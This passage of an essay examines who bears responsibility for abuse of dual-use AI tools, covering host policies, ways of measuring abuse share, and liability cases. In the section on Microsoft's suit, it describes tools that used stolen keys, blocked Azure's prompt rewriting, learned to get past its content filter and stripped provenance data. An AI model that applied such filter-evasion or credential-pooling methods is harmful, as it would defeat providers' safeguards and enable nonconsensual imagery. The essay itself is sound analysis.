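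TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year* (2025) reports that in 2024 people contested or withdrew only 41 of more than 2,000 copyright notices, and that 103 projects stayed online as a result. Most of the notices may have been justified. But developers must identify themselves to contest a notice, so some anonymous developers may have preferred to lose their projects.

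GitHub's *Transparency Center* listed 30,371 disabled projects and 8,829 hidden accounts for 2024 under the heading "Appeals and reinstatements". The summary doesn't sort them by type of abuse, so readers can't tell from it how often GitHub acts against deepfake tools. It also lists 500 disclosures of user information in response to 577 requests. Maintainers mostly lack the power to make such disclosures, but a host may be able to help investigators identify an abuser even when it leaves the software online.

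### What the law requires of hosts

In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Act protects hosts from most claims over what their users upload, even when the host knows about the material. It does not protect them from federal criminal prosecution, intellectual property claims, some claims about sex trafficking, or claims over material they helped to create. Civitai stores adapters that other people made, but it has also let users generate images through the site, and a court might decide that it helped to create those images.

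Copyright has its own rules under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A host that promptly removes material after a valid notice keeps its protection from liability, and the uploader can file a counter-notice. In March 2026 the Supreme Court further reduced the risk of liability in *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. GitHub's *Developer policy update* explains that a provider isn't automatically liable for its users' infringement without evidence that the provider intended to encourage or materially contribute to it.

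GitHub had joined other companies in arguing for such a standard, because it receives thousands of automated, incomplete or inaccurate notices. If awareness alone made it liable, it would have a strong incentive to remove lawful projects. This is a good reason not to hold hosts liable for every complaint they ignore, but a much weaker reason for a host to do nothing about a complaint that its own staff have confirmed.

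In the European Union, a host loses its protection under the Digital Services Act if it knows about specific illegal content and fails to act quickly. Hosts must give people a way to report such content, tell them what was decided, and give uploaders reasons for any restriction. Gorwa and Veale explain that a notice establishes a host's knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. An adapter advertised for producing child abuse material would meet that standard, but a general face-swapping program normally wouldn't. The strictest duties, such as assessing risks across the whole service, apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023.

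The US Take It Down Act of 2025 is narrower but has a fixed deadline. It gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to report intimate images of themselves published without their consent, including images made with AI. A platform must remove a reported image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

The Act applies to services that mainly provide a forum for user-generated content. Civitai's image galleries fit this description well. It is debatable whether GitHub does, because users supply everything on it but mostly use it to develop software. Even if the Act covers GitHub, the duty to remove content applies to images. A woman could demand that GitHub remove a fake nude of her from a project's documentation, but not the program that made it.

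An adapter trained to imitate her is a harder case, since the file can produce the image on request. Gorwa and Veale ask when the law should treat a model as equivalent to an image it could produce. British law on child abuse imagery already covers data that can be converted into an indecent image that looks like a photograph of a child, which would include some models. Kamachee and colleagues note that Arkansas instead lets its attorney general sue a "provider or developer" of image-generation technology used to make such deepfakes, if it lacked reasonable safeguards. A host that runs models for its visitors might count as a provider.

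### Objections to hosts as gatekeepers

One objection is that gatekeeping would give hosts too much power over research. The removal of the Exchange code supports this objection, because security teams also learn from working attacks. iperov argued that if deepfake developers went underground, nobody could train detectors on their work. Supporters of gatekeeping can reply that GitHub narrowed its malware policy after researchers protested, and left DeepFaceLab's code alone. Both cases suggest that a host can adopt a reasonable rule if it consults its users, but also that researchers with a large audience get a better hearing than a student with an obscure project would.

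Critics also say that hosts enforce their rules inconsistently. Gorwa and Veale found copies of DeepNude on GitHub in autumn 2023, four years after GitHub had begun removing them. After Civitai banned models of real people, users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests and a policy that forbade them. This shows that a rule accomplishes little without enough staff to enforce it, and that abusers will look for the host with the slowest moderators. These failures aren't a reason for hosts to stop trying, since the remaining models were easy to identify and Hugging Face could have removed them sooner.

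The most serious objection to GitHub's role as a gatekeeper is that Microsoft owns it. When GitHub removed the Exchange code, it was protecting customers of its owner's product. The decision may have been honest, since many organisations had not yet installed the fix, but outsiders could not be sure. AI gateways create a similar conflict. Microsoft sells access to AI models through its cloud service and has sued over the use of stolen credentials. If GitHub began removing tools for pooling accounts, it would be judging software that costs its owner money. Some removals might be justified, but people would reasonably suspect GitHub's motives.

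GitHub could reduce that suspicion by publishing its reasons in cases that affect Microsoft and letting someone outside the company hear appeals. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets users of all but the smallest platforms take removal disputes to a certified outside body, though the body's decisions don't bind the platform.

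## Whether anyone can show that a tool is mostly used for abuse

Supporters of all three positions make claims about how much of a tool's use is abusive. People who hold only the misuser responsible say that restrictions mainly burden honest users. People who want a maintainer to remove a feature say that few honest users need it, and a host that judges a project by its actual use has to know what that use is. Anyone who says that criminals "predominantly" use a gateway is saying that its abuse share is above one half:

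abuse share = abusive units ÷ all units

The share of a tool's use that is abusive could be measured in installations, users, requests or dollars lost. To work it out, someone has to define abuse, then count both the abuse and the lawful use. Lawful use is hard to count because it mostly happens in private and nobody has a reason to report it.

### Abusers who use a tool, and users who abuse it

Zhang and colleagues traced 11 of the CISPA audit's 17 relays, about 65%, to open-source gateways. That figure measures the share of abusers who use a kind of tool, whereas "predominantly" refers to the share of a tool's users who are abusers. The second share can be much smaller, because a tool that most abusers use may also have many legitimate users.

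Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, connects the two shares:

P(abuser | tool) = P(tool | abuser) × P(abuser) ÷ P(tool)

P(abuser | tool) is the share of the tool's users who are abusers, and P(tool | abuser) is the share of abusers who use the tool. P(abuser) is the share of the whole population who are abusers, and P(tool) is the share who use the tool.

The figures in this example are invented, except for the 65%, which matches the audit. Suppose there are 400,000 AI gateway installations in total, and 2,000 of them are relay services. One gateway accounts for 100,000 installations, and 65% of the relays run on it. Then P(abuser) is 0.5%, P(tool) is 25%, and Bayes' rule gives 0.65 × 0.005 ÷ 0.25, so 1.3% of that gateway's installations are relays. Counting directly gives the same answer, since 65% of 2,000 relays is 1,300, out of 100,000 installations.

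So abuse could account for about 1% of a gateway's installations even if most relays use that gateway. If it had only 2,600 installations, the same 1,300 relays would make up half of them. Nobody has published a reliable installation count for One API or New API, so the audit's 65% can't be converted into an abuse share.

### How the unit changes the answer

Now suppose each relay serves 500 people and every other installation serves three. The relays then have 650,000 users and the other 98,700 installations have 296,100, so the abuse share by users is about 69%. The table adds two changes to the assumptions, and again every figure is invented.

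| What is counted | Abusive | Other | Abuse share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installations | 1,300 | 98,700 | 1.3% |
| Users | 650,000 | 296,100 | 69% |
| Users, if only the tenth of relays that run on stolen access count as abusive | 65,000 | 881,100 | 7% |
| Users, if one lawful installation serves a million people | 650,000 | 1,296,100 | 33% |

About 1% of this gateway's installations are relays, but most of the people it serves are customers of relays, so its defenders and critics could each cite a true statistic.

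The definition of abuse matters as much as the unit being counted, and Qian could not verify how many relays run on stolen cards. The CISPA audit also did not count every reseller as a relay. Zhang and colleagues left out OpenRouter, which discloses where it sends requests. OpenRouter reports 10 million users, according to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of how relays share access keys. One lawful service of that size could have more users than hundreds of relays combined, but it would add only one to a count of installations.

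The right unit to count depends on the decision. A maintainer considering removing a feature needs to know how many operators would miss it, so installations are a sensible unit. A provider that wants to know how much of its traffic goes to resellers should count requests or revenue. None of these units is a good measure of how badly people were hurt.

### Tor, where people have tried to measure it

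Tor, the anonymity network, is one of the few dual-use tools with published estimates of how people use it. *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* (Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, 2020) uses data from Tor's entry nodes, the computers through which people join the network, to estimate that about 6.7% of users in an average country connected to hidden services on an average day. Hidden services are sites that exist only inside Tor, and people disproportionately use them for illicit purposes.

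The researchers treated a visit to a hidden service as a sign of likely harm. In *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, a blog post about the study, Lindner accepts that some hidden services are harmless and that some ordinary websites are harmful. Facebook runs a hidden service, for example, and its visitors would count towards the 6.7%, while a fraudster who used Tor to reach an ordinary shop would not. The 6.7% average also seems to give every country equal weight. Lindner points to small countries such as Liechtenstein, which have few Tor users but an unusually high percentage visiting hidden services, so the share among all the world's users may differ. The share visiting hidden services was 7.8% in politically free countries and 4.8% in unfree ones, where more people use Tor to reach ordinary websites.

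Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attacks, published a very different figure in 2016. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in *The Trouble with Tor* that 94% of the requests Cloudflare saw from Tor were malicious. He meant automated requests intended to harm its customers, such as spam and scans for security flaws.

Both figures could be roughly right, because they measure different things and cover different kinds of abuse. If a thousand people each load 100 pages a day, they make 100,000 requests. If one abuser also runs a program that sends 1.6 million requests a day, about 19 a second, then 94% of the traffic is malicious, though only about one user in a thousand is an abuser.

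Cloudflare's figure may also be wrong. In *The Trouble with CloudFlare*, the Tor Project called it unlikely and suspected that the company had labelled all traffic from an address as malicious if the address had ever sent spam. Many people share each Tor address, so one spammer could make everyone else's requests count as abuse. The Tor Project also cited a finding by Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, that visitors from Tor were about as likely to buy something as other visitors.

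Other companies' figures don't settle the matter. eWEEK reported that Distil Networks, which blocks automated traffic, found that 48% of traffic from Tor and other proxies broke its rules. Its chief executive said that a small number of users can easily create a lot of malicious traffic. A slide from Akamai gave a ratio of 1 to 380 for Tor exit nodes, the computers where traffic leaves the network, and 1 to 11,500 for other addresses. In *The Akamai slide Alec posted*, the cryptographer Ian Goldberg (2016) could not tell what these ratios counted. If they counted addresses, only about three exit nodes would have sent anything malicious, which he found hard to believe.

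### What usage data leaves out

Nobody has estimates of abuse for AI gateways, agent frameworks or fine-tuning kits that are as good as those for Tor. People who argue about these tools rely on indirect evidence, and each kind is biased.

Download counts are the easiest usage figures to find. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* calls the counts for Python packages "highly inaccurate". Installers reuse saved copies, which lowers the count, some people run scripts to inflate it, and unofficial mirrors can push it either way. In the guide's example, pytest, a program for testing software, had 26 million downloads in 30 days, presumably in large part because automated systems reinstall it for each round of tests. A company that rebuilds its servers every night could download a gateway 365 times a year, while a relay operator with 500 customers might download it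 once. Download counts could therefore overstate lawful use.

Stars are worse evidence, because people can buy them. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred one project and then became inactive, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at about the same time. Most of the 6 million suspected fake stars they found promoted short-lived projects containing malware, but AI projects were among the main recipients of the rest. Fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal, so a few fake stars on a gateway don't show that its maintainer bought them. Genuine stars also correlate only moderately with use.

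Internet scans count installations directly. For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned the internet every day for a year, looking for publicly reachable copies of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. They found 16,059 addresses on the last day and 152,137 over the year, 26.4% of which appeared on only one day. A hypothetical list of 1,300 suspect installations would make up 8% of the daily count but less than 1% of the yearly one. Some of the difference between the two counts probably comes from installations that changed address.

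Scans also miss installations behind firewalls or proxies that require a login, which is where a company that sets up its gateway carefully will usually put it. Relays have to be reachable by their customers, so a scan would probably find a larger proportion of them than of the lawful installations, and overstate the abuse share. Xu and colleagues did not scan unusual ports, and missing any relays there would understate it.

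Incident reports describe only abusers, because investigators start with an attack and then identify the software. Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on its security consultants' casework, its own research and what it sees on Gemini. These sources provide good evidence that a state-linked group used Claude-Relay-Service to pool accounts, but they don't show how many people use the program to share a subscription with friends. They also provide little evidence about abuse of private individuals, who don't hire consultants when someone makes a fake nude of them.

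Support requests come from people who can't get the program to work, so they miss abusers skilled enough not to need help, and careful abusers who do write wouldn't mention their purpose. In the deepfake project that Widder and colleagues studied, crash logs revealed pornographic uses to a project leader. Those logs are good evidence that such use happened but, for the same reasons, a poor basis for estimating its share. A project that bans abusers from its forum will also see fewer of them there, whether or not any of them stop.

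Resellers' listings reveal only the businesses that advertise, and what researchers find depends on where they look. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that they found through chatbots' recommendations, community lists and web searches. They required an English interface and payment by card or PayPal, which excluded many of the Chinese businesses that take WeChat or Alipay. Half of their relays charged the official price or more, while the relays at the top of Lenhard's list sold at discounts of over 90%. They flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays, but only two of the other ten, because their answers differed from the official model's. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag, so even a careful judgment about one relay may soon be out of date.

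These biases make it much easier to disprove a claim that abuse predominates than to prove it. In the invented example, anyone who found more than 1,300 lawful installations would have disproved the claim for installations, without finding the other 97,000. Proving it would require a nearly complete count of lawful users. These claims are most convincing for tools with hardly any lawful use, like an adapter that draws a named woman naked, and for those tools the design is better evidence than any count. This may be one reason some laws depend on what a tool is "primarily designed" to do.

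### How much harm the tool adds

Suppose someone did establish the abuse share. They would still need to know how many people use the tool, how much harm each abusive use does, and how much of that harm would have happened anyway. The last of these is the tool's marginal contribution:

added harm = users × abuse share × harm per abuser × fraction of that harm that would not occur without the tool

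Some abusers do much more harm than others. A professor who buys cheap access to Claude through a relay costs the provider some revenue, whereas the thieves in Okta's case left a software architect with a $25,000 bill. An abuse share that counts them equally is a poor measure of how much harm a gateway does.

The next table compares two hypothetical tools, a popular fine-tuning kit and an obscure program for undressing women in photographs. It assumes that each abuser targets two people.

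| | Fine-tuning kit | Undressing program |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Abuse share | 1% | 90% |
| Abusers | 5,000 | 900 |
| People targeted | 10,000 | 1,800 |
| Abusers who would give up without it | 40% | 10% |
| People who would be spared | 4,000 | 180 |

The kit adds about 22 times as much harm as the undressing program, despite its far lower abuse share, because it has many more users and fewer substitutes. The undressing program is still the better candidate for removal, because only 100 lawful users would lose it, compared with 495,000 for the kit. But a safeguard that lawful users would barely notice makes more sense in the kit. A maintainer can therefore cite an abuse share of 1% as a good reason to keep the kit available, but that share doesn't justify doing nothing about the abuse.

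Kapoor and colleagues propose a similar test for AI models that anyone can download. An analyst names the threat, then describes the risk and the defences that existed before open models. The analyst then gives evidence of added risk, assesses how easy it is to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Six of the seven misuse studies they reviewed left at least one of these steps incomplete. They warn that the test doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks.

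They applied the test to fake sexual images and found that open models added considerable risk. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced over 100,000 before open image models spread. But users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, people with no expertise can use it.

In February 2024, they judged the added risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because attackers already had tools such as Metasploit and defenders could use AI too. They knew of no case then in which malicious users had automated such searches with open models. Google has since reported a group using the agent framework Strix to find and check vulnerabilities automatically, so the evidence behind this judgment is out of date, although Google did not say which model the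 group ran.

The fraction of abuse that would not occur without a tool is the hardest number to estimate, because nobody can observe what abusers would have done without it. The fraction may be small for a gateway, because some operators apparently have alternatives. In the CISPA audit, six of the 17 relays were not among those built on open-source gateways.

The test has a problem when applied to one project at a time. If ten gateways are equally good for reselling access, removing any one of them would achieve almost nothing, and each maintainer could truthfully say so. Removing the resale features from all ten might achieve a lot. The maintainers could agree on a common default, but a host is better placed to act on all ten at once, so a host should apply the test to the whole group.

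### Who could measure abuse better

Model providers have the most useful data, since they see the requests and the accounts that send them. But they can't easily count the people behind an account. Sun and colleagues tested five open-source gateways with OpenAI and Anthropic and found that none tied customers to separate provider credentials by default. A relay with 500 customers and a company with 500 employees could each look like one customer. Providers also compete with relays that resell access at lower prices, so they have an interest in calling all resale abuse.

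Sun and colleagues recommend that gateways pass the provider a separate code for each customer, because customers who share a credential can sometimes find out whether someone else has sent the same text. They estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. The codes would also let a provider count an honest gateway's customers, though a dishonest operator could invent codes. However, the provider could follow one person's requests over time and may be able to identify that person from them.

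Code hosts could record which accounts download a project and compare those accounts with abuse reports. That would show who downloaded a program but not what they did with it. It would also create a list of everyone who downloaded a sensitive tool, which a government could demand.

Researchers who scan the internet could look more closely at each installation. Xu and colleagues asked each address only for its version and its list of models, sent no prompts, and kept the addresses private. To find out what an installation was for, they would have had to use a stranger's system without permission or read its logs. Withholding the addresses protected the owners, but other researchers can't check the data.

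Cloudflare faced the same choice with Tor. Prince wrote that the company could probably have told human visitors from bots more accurately by tracking individual browsers, but that this would be "creepy" and would take away users' anonymity, so it relied on cruder signals. A hospital that had to prove its gateway was lawful would face a similar choice, because its most convincing evidence would be its staff's requests, which may contain patients' details.

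## When the law treats an author as a participant

Under most laws that can make a software author liable for other people's abuse, courts look at what the author built, how they promoted it, and what they knew or intended. The proportion of the tool's use that is abusive does not decide liability. Courts have rarely applied these laws to AI tools, so most of the guidance comes from cases about video recorders, file-sharing, hacking software and cryptocurrency.

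### Microsoft's case over stolen Azure keys

A civil suit by Microsoft comes closest to the situation of a gateway's maintainer. Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in the Eastern District of Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that's bypassing AI safety measures*. The company accused them of using stolen keys to get into its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. The court unsealed the complaint in January 2025, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed that February, names four defendants and describes their software in detail, though everything in it is an allegation.

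Microsoft alleges that the group combined two programs. One, called de3u, gave people a simple form for requesting images from OpenAI's DALL-E model, so that they could use a stolen key without writing code. Azure rewrites prompts by default as a safety measure, and de3u tried to prevent this. It also reported when Azure's filter rejected a prompt, which helped the group learn how to get around the filter.

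The other program was OAI Reverse Proxy, the open-source software behind the proxies that Sysdig examined. According to Microsoft, the proxy forwarded de3u's requests to the Azure accounts whose keys the group had stolen, then fetched the finished images and saved copies. The system could also remove data identifying an image as made with Azure. Users allegedly produced thousands of harmful images this way, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

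Microsoft says the defendants created the proxy software and designed it specifically to carry traffic from de3u. That is doubtful, because the same filing describes one defendant's copy as working with several companies' AI services and another's as working with Google's, much as an ordinary gateway would.

Microsoft's blog post about the amended complaint, *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, divides the network into three groups. Creators developed the tools, providers modified and supplied them, and users made the images. The post's diagram lists two creators, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and an unnamed American. The division is rough, since the diagram lists Arian Yadegarnia of Iran as a provider even though Microsoft alleges in court that Yadegarnia controlled de3u's source code.

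Yuen's position matters most to maintainers. Microsoft identifies Yuen partly by a copy of the proxy on GitHub. It accuses Yuen of more than publishing code, since it also alleges access to what appear to be stolen Google keys, but it names Yuen in only two of its seven claims.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Names Yuen |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Getting into Azure's computers without authorisation | No |
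| Copyright law, circumvention | Getting past the key system and content filters | No |
| Copyright law, trafficking | Supplying technology designed to get past them | Yes |
| Trademark law | Making or distributing images with Microsoft's mark in their data | No |
| Racketeering | Running an enterprise through a pattern of fraud | Yes |
| Trespass to chattels | Burdening Microsoft's computers | No |
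| Interference with contracts | Using up the funds of Microsoft's customers | No |

In a general paragraph, Microsoft also accuses every defendant of aiding the others. But the trafficking claim is the most likely to apply to someone who only wrote code, because a person can be liable for supplying a tool without having broken into anything. Microsoft asks for $200 to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of trafficking, or $500,000 to $6.25 million for 2,500 acts. For the racketeering claim, it would have to prove that Yuen took part in an enterprise that repeatedly committed wire fraud or fraud with stolen credentials.

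Microsoft's amended complaint drops the claims against Doe 2, a person in Illinois who allegedly had access to the proxy's public repository on another code host. Microsoft dismissed the claims "without prejudice", so it can bring them again. It said it did this to avoid complications if criminal proceedings ran alongside the civil suit. The dismissal therefore does not settle whether publishing the proxy was lawful, and Microsoft still lists Doe 2 as a member of the alleged enterprise.

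The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. Microsoft said in 2025 that it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists the company's cases up to June 2026 and reports no judgment, arrest or conviction in this one, though it reports arrests or prison sentences in others. The suit quickly disrupted the group's service, but it has not established whether the author of a reverse proxy is liable for what thieves do with it.

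### Programs designed to get past a barrier

The trafficking claim relies on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. It is unlawful to offer the public a technology, or any part of one, for getting past a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, if any of these is true:

- its makers "primarily designed or produced" it for that purpose
- it has "only limited commercially significant purpose or use" apart from that
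- the supplier markets it for that purpose, or knows that a partner does

Microsoft argues that Azure's own software is the copyrighted work and that its key system is the barrier. Courts disagree about whether using a genuine but stolen credential circumvents such a barrier. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), a federal court in New York held that a company had not circumvented a barrier by logging in with another firm's password. Other courts have reached the opposite conclusion.

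Suppose the maintainer of a general gateway such as One API knows that relays run it but has never promoted it to them. That knowledge makes no difference under section 1201. Companies use the gateway to manage their own keys, so it has plenty of lawful use, and the maintainer neither designed it mainly to get past a barrier nor marketed it for that.

The words "or any part" create a greater risk, because a provider could challenge a feature the maintainer added only to disguise resold traffic, even if the rest of the program was lawful. The provider would still have to persuade a court that its system for spotting shared accounts controls access to a copyrighted work. Maintainers of tools made for pooling accounts therefore face more risk under this law than maintainers of ordinary gateways.

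Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that the United States has joined, extends a similar idea to criminal law. Member countries agree to punish people who produce, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as unauthorised access, if they act without right and intend the program to be used for such an offence. The article excludes authorised security testing. Countries may opt out of most of it, but not the ban on selling or distributing stolen passwords and access codes.

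The treaty's explanatory report records that the drafters rejected a ban limited to programs made exclusively for crime because prosecutors could rarely prove that purpose. They also rejected a ban on every program that criminals might use, because it would cover lawful products. They expected their compromise to exclude dual-use programs in most cases.

The gateway's maintainer would not be guilty under article 6, because they neither designed the program primarily for intrusion nor intend anyone to use it that way. Article 6 also covers programs "adapted" primarily for that purpose, which matters more for forks. Whoever made the stealth forks of OAI Reverse Proxy arguably adapted it primarily for unauthorised access, whatever the original author intended.

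### Promotion and knowledge in copyright law

American courts have dealt with the makers of dual-use technology mostly in copyright cases. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because people used it to copy television programmes. The appeals court held Sony liable, finding that infringement was the recorder's main use, or at least its most conspicuous one. The Supreme Court reversed because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. A high share of infringing use was therefore not enough to make the seller liable.

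In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that a jury could find two file-sharing companies liable even though their software had lawful uses, because they had promoted it as a tool for infringement. They had advertised to users of earlier infringing services, declined to install filters, and earned more as people used the software more. But the Court noted that the lack of filters would not have been enough without other evidence of intent.

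In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court turned these precedents into a strict rule. A provider is liable for customers' copyright infringement only if it intended its service for that use. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider "induced" the infringement or that the service is "tailored to" it. A service is tailored to infringement only if it lacks substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

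Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers, received 163,148 notices in roughly two years that its customers were infringing copyright. It cut off 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. The seven in the majority said that knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is never enough to make a provider liable.

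If courts applied the same rule to AI tools, the maintainer who knows about relays but doesn't promote the gateway to them would not be liable, even after ignoring many complaints. CLIProxyAPI's position would be weaker because a court might treat its sponsorship by relay services as promotion, though the court would also consider what the sponsors do and how the project describes itself.

Lawyers have criticised the decision. Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected an older standard under which knowledge plus a material contribution to the infringement was enough for liability. Cotropia and Gibson (2026) argue in *Getting Online Copyright Right* that the majority misdescribed precedent and distorted the ordinary meaning of "intent".

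Two justices, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but not the rule. Sotomayor noted that an internet provider could now, without being liable, sell a connection to a man who says that the other provider in town cut him off for years of piracy. Under the majority's rule, it would likewise be hard to hold a maintainer liable for giving patient technical help to a relay operator who says that providers keep closing the stolen accounts the operator uses, unless that help amounted to encouragement.

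But *Cox* is a copyright ruling. A relay that runs on stolen keys usually doesn't infringe copyright, and neither does a man who makes a fake nude from a photograph he took himself. For these harms, a maintainer can cite *Cox* only by analogy.

### Helping a particular wrongdoer

The general American rules on aiding and abetting cover many other harms. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack sued social media companies for hosting the group's propaganda and recommending it to users. The Supreme Court asked whether the companies had "consciously and culpably" taken part in a wrongful act to help it succeed. It ruled for the companies because they had not given ISIS special treatment and their connection to the attack was too remote. In 2025 the Court also unanimously rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided dealers who illegally sold weapons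 to traffickers.

Sotomayor's opinion in *Cox* describes a limit to this protection. A person who gives someone a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, may have intentionally aided the shooting even without wanting it. The certainty has to concern a particular recipient or act. Otherwise a kitchen knife manufacturer would be liable for stabbings, because it can be certain that some of its customers will commit them.

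The gateway's maintainer gives no one special treatment by publishing the same release for everybody, even if relay operators also benefit from an ordinary bug fix in it. But if an operator writes that the keys they use are stolen, and the maintainer sends them a script for switching between keys before the owners notice, the maintainer has acted to help a particular thief. A court could then infer that the maintainer meant the theft to succeed. A maintainer who reads such a message can avoid this risk by not helping.

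### What a supplier believes

British law gives more weight to a supplier's beliefs. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an article, including a program, intending that someone use it for hacking. Supplying an article "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit or assist a hacking offence is a separate offence, even if the supplier doesn't want any hacking to happen. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

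A gateway's maintainer who knows about the relay trade is at greater risk here than under the American rules, because some relays use stolen keys, and using a stolen key to get into a provider's computers is unauthorised access. Much depends on whether "likely" refers to misuse by somebody or by a particular person who downloads the program. In the earlier invented example, 1,300 of a gateway's 100,000 installations were relays, so its maintainer could be sure that somebody would misuse the program but think it unlikely that any particular downloader would.

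The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance helps maintainers because prosecutors must consider whether someone developed the tool solely for hacking, whether it is available through legitimate channels, and whether it has a substantial base of lawful users. The last factor is one of the few places where something like the abuse share matters, though prosecutors judge it roughly and don't need a count. The guidance makes a prosecution of One API's maintainers very unlikely. It would be less help to someone who published a stealth fork of OAI Reverse Proxy.

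English law also has a general offence, under the Serious Crime Act 2007, of doing something capable of assisting a crime while believing that someone will commit the crime and that the act will assist it. A defendant who shows that they acted reasonably has a defence. That defence would probably cover a volunteer who kept publishing a gateway used mainly by companies, but it would not cover one who coached a thief.

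### Taylor Huddleston and NanoCore

Prosecutors have sometimes charged authors who did not commit the intrusions or thefts themselves. Taylor Huddleston, a programmer from Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling a computer remotely. It could secretly record what people typed, steal their passwords and turn on their webcams. Huddleston sold it on Hack Forums, a website popular with novice hackers. He also wrote Net Seal, which other authors used to sell and license their programs.

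Huddleston told the Daily Beast in 2017 that he had meant NanoCore as a cheap tool for people such as school administrators and worried parents, and that he had disabled the copies of customers who openly used it for hacking. That July he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and admitted that he had intended people to use the program maliciously. In February 2018 a judge in the Eastern District of Virginia sentenced him to 33 months in prison. The US Justice Department said that people had used NanoCore to infect or try to infect more than 100,000 computers, and that Huddleston had used Net Seal to help another author sell a keylogger.

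Because Huddleston pleaded guilty, no jury decided whether writing and selling NanoCore was enough to make him an accomplice. Unlike a typical maintainer, he was paid for each copy, chose a marketplace full of likely abusers, and included features that make sense mainly for spying. His efforts against abusive customers did not protect him once he had admitted his intent, so banning abusers may not outweigh evidence from a program's features and advertising.

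### Roman Storm and Tornado Cash

The prosecution of Roman Storm, a developer of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, has worried many open-source programmers. After the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash and GitHub removed its code, federal prosecutors in New York charged him in 2023 with conspiring to launder money, evade sanctions and run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They alleged that, besides publishing code, Storm and his partners ran and paid for Tornado Cash's website, promoted the service and stood to profit from it while knowing that criminals used it.

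In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of the money-transmitting conspiracy but could not agree on the other two charges, which prosecutors want to retry. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that Judge Katherine Polk Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027 because she had not yet ruled on his request for an acquittal. According to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that filed a brief in the case, the conviction carries up to five years in prison, and it was unclear whether the judge would sentence him before the retrial.

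Storm has asked the judge to find the prosecution's evidence legally insufficient and acquit him. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* reports that she signalled at a hearing that a decision might take some time. His lawyers had cited *Cox*, and prosecutors replied that a copyright ruling did not apply, as Mahasenan (2026) reports in *DOJ Rejects Tornado Cash Developer's Dismissal Bid*. If the judge accepted the lawyers' argument, developers of AI tools would have a useful precedent for applying *Cox* outside copyright.

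The DeFi Education Fund warned the court that upholding the conviction would let the government prosecute any developer whose code other people later misused. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* quotes the warning and reports that members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill in February 2026 to protect developers from prosecution. The warning is overstated if the jury relied on what Storm did to run the service, as prosecutors urged. But writing software is harder to separate from running it for Tornado Cash than for most programs, because its core code ran on a blockchain where its authors could no longer change it.

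People who resell access to AI models don't need an equivalent licence, so the charge on which the jury convicted Storm has no direct counterpart for gateways. His case is most relevant to maintainers who also run a service. Someone who writes a gateway and uses it to run a public relay handles customers' money and requests, so they can't rely on the argument that they only published code.

### Laws on tools for making sexual images

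Legislators have begun to write rules for particular kinds of AI tool, starting with those for sexual images. The British government introduced its Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025 with a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator for child sexual abuse material, punishable by up to five years in prison. The bill covers programs and electronic data "made or adapted" for that use, so it can apply to a LoRA adapter as well as a complete program. It goes further than section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act by criminalising possession alone.

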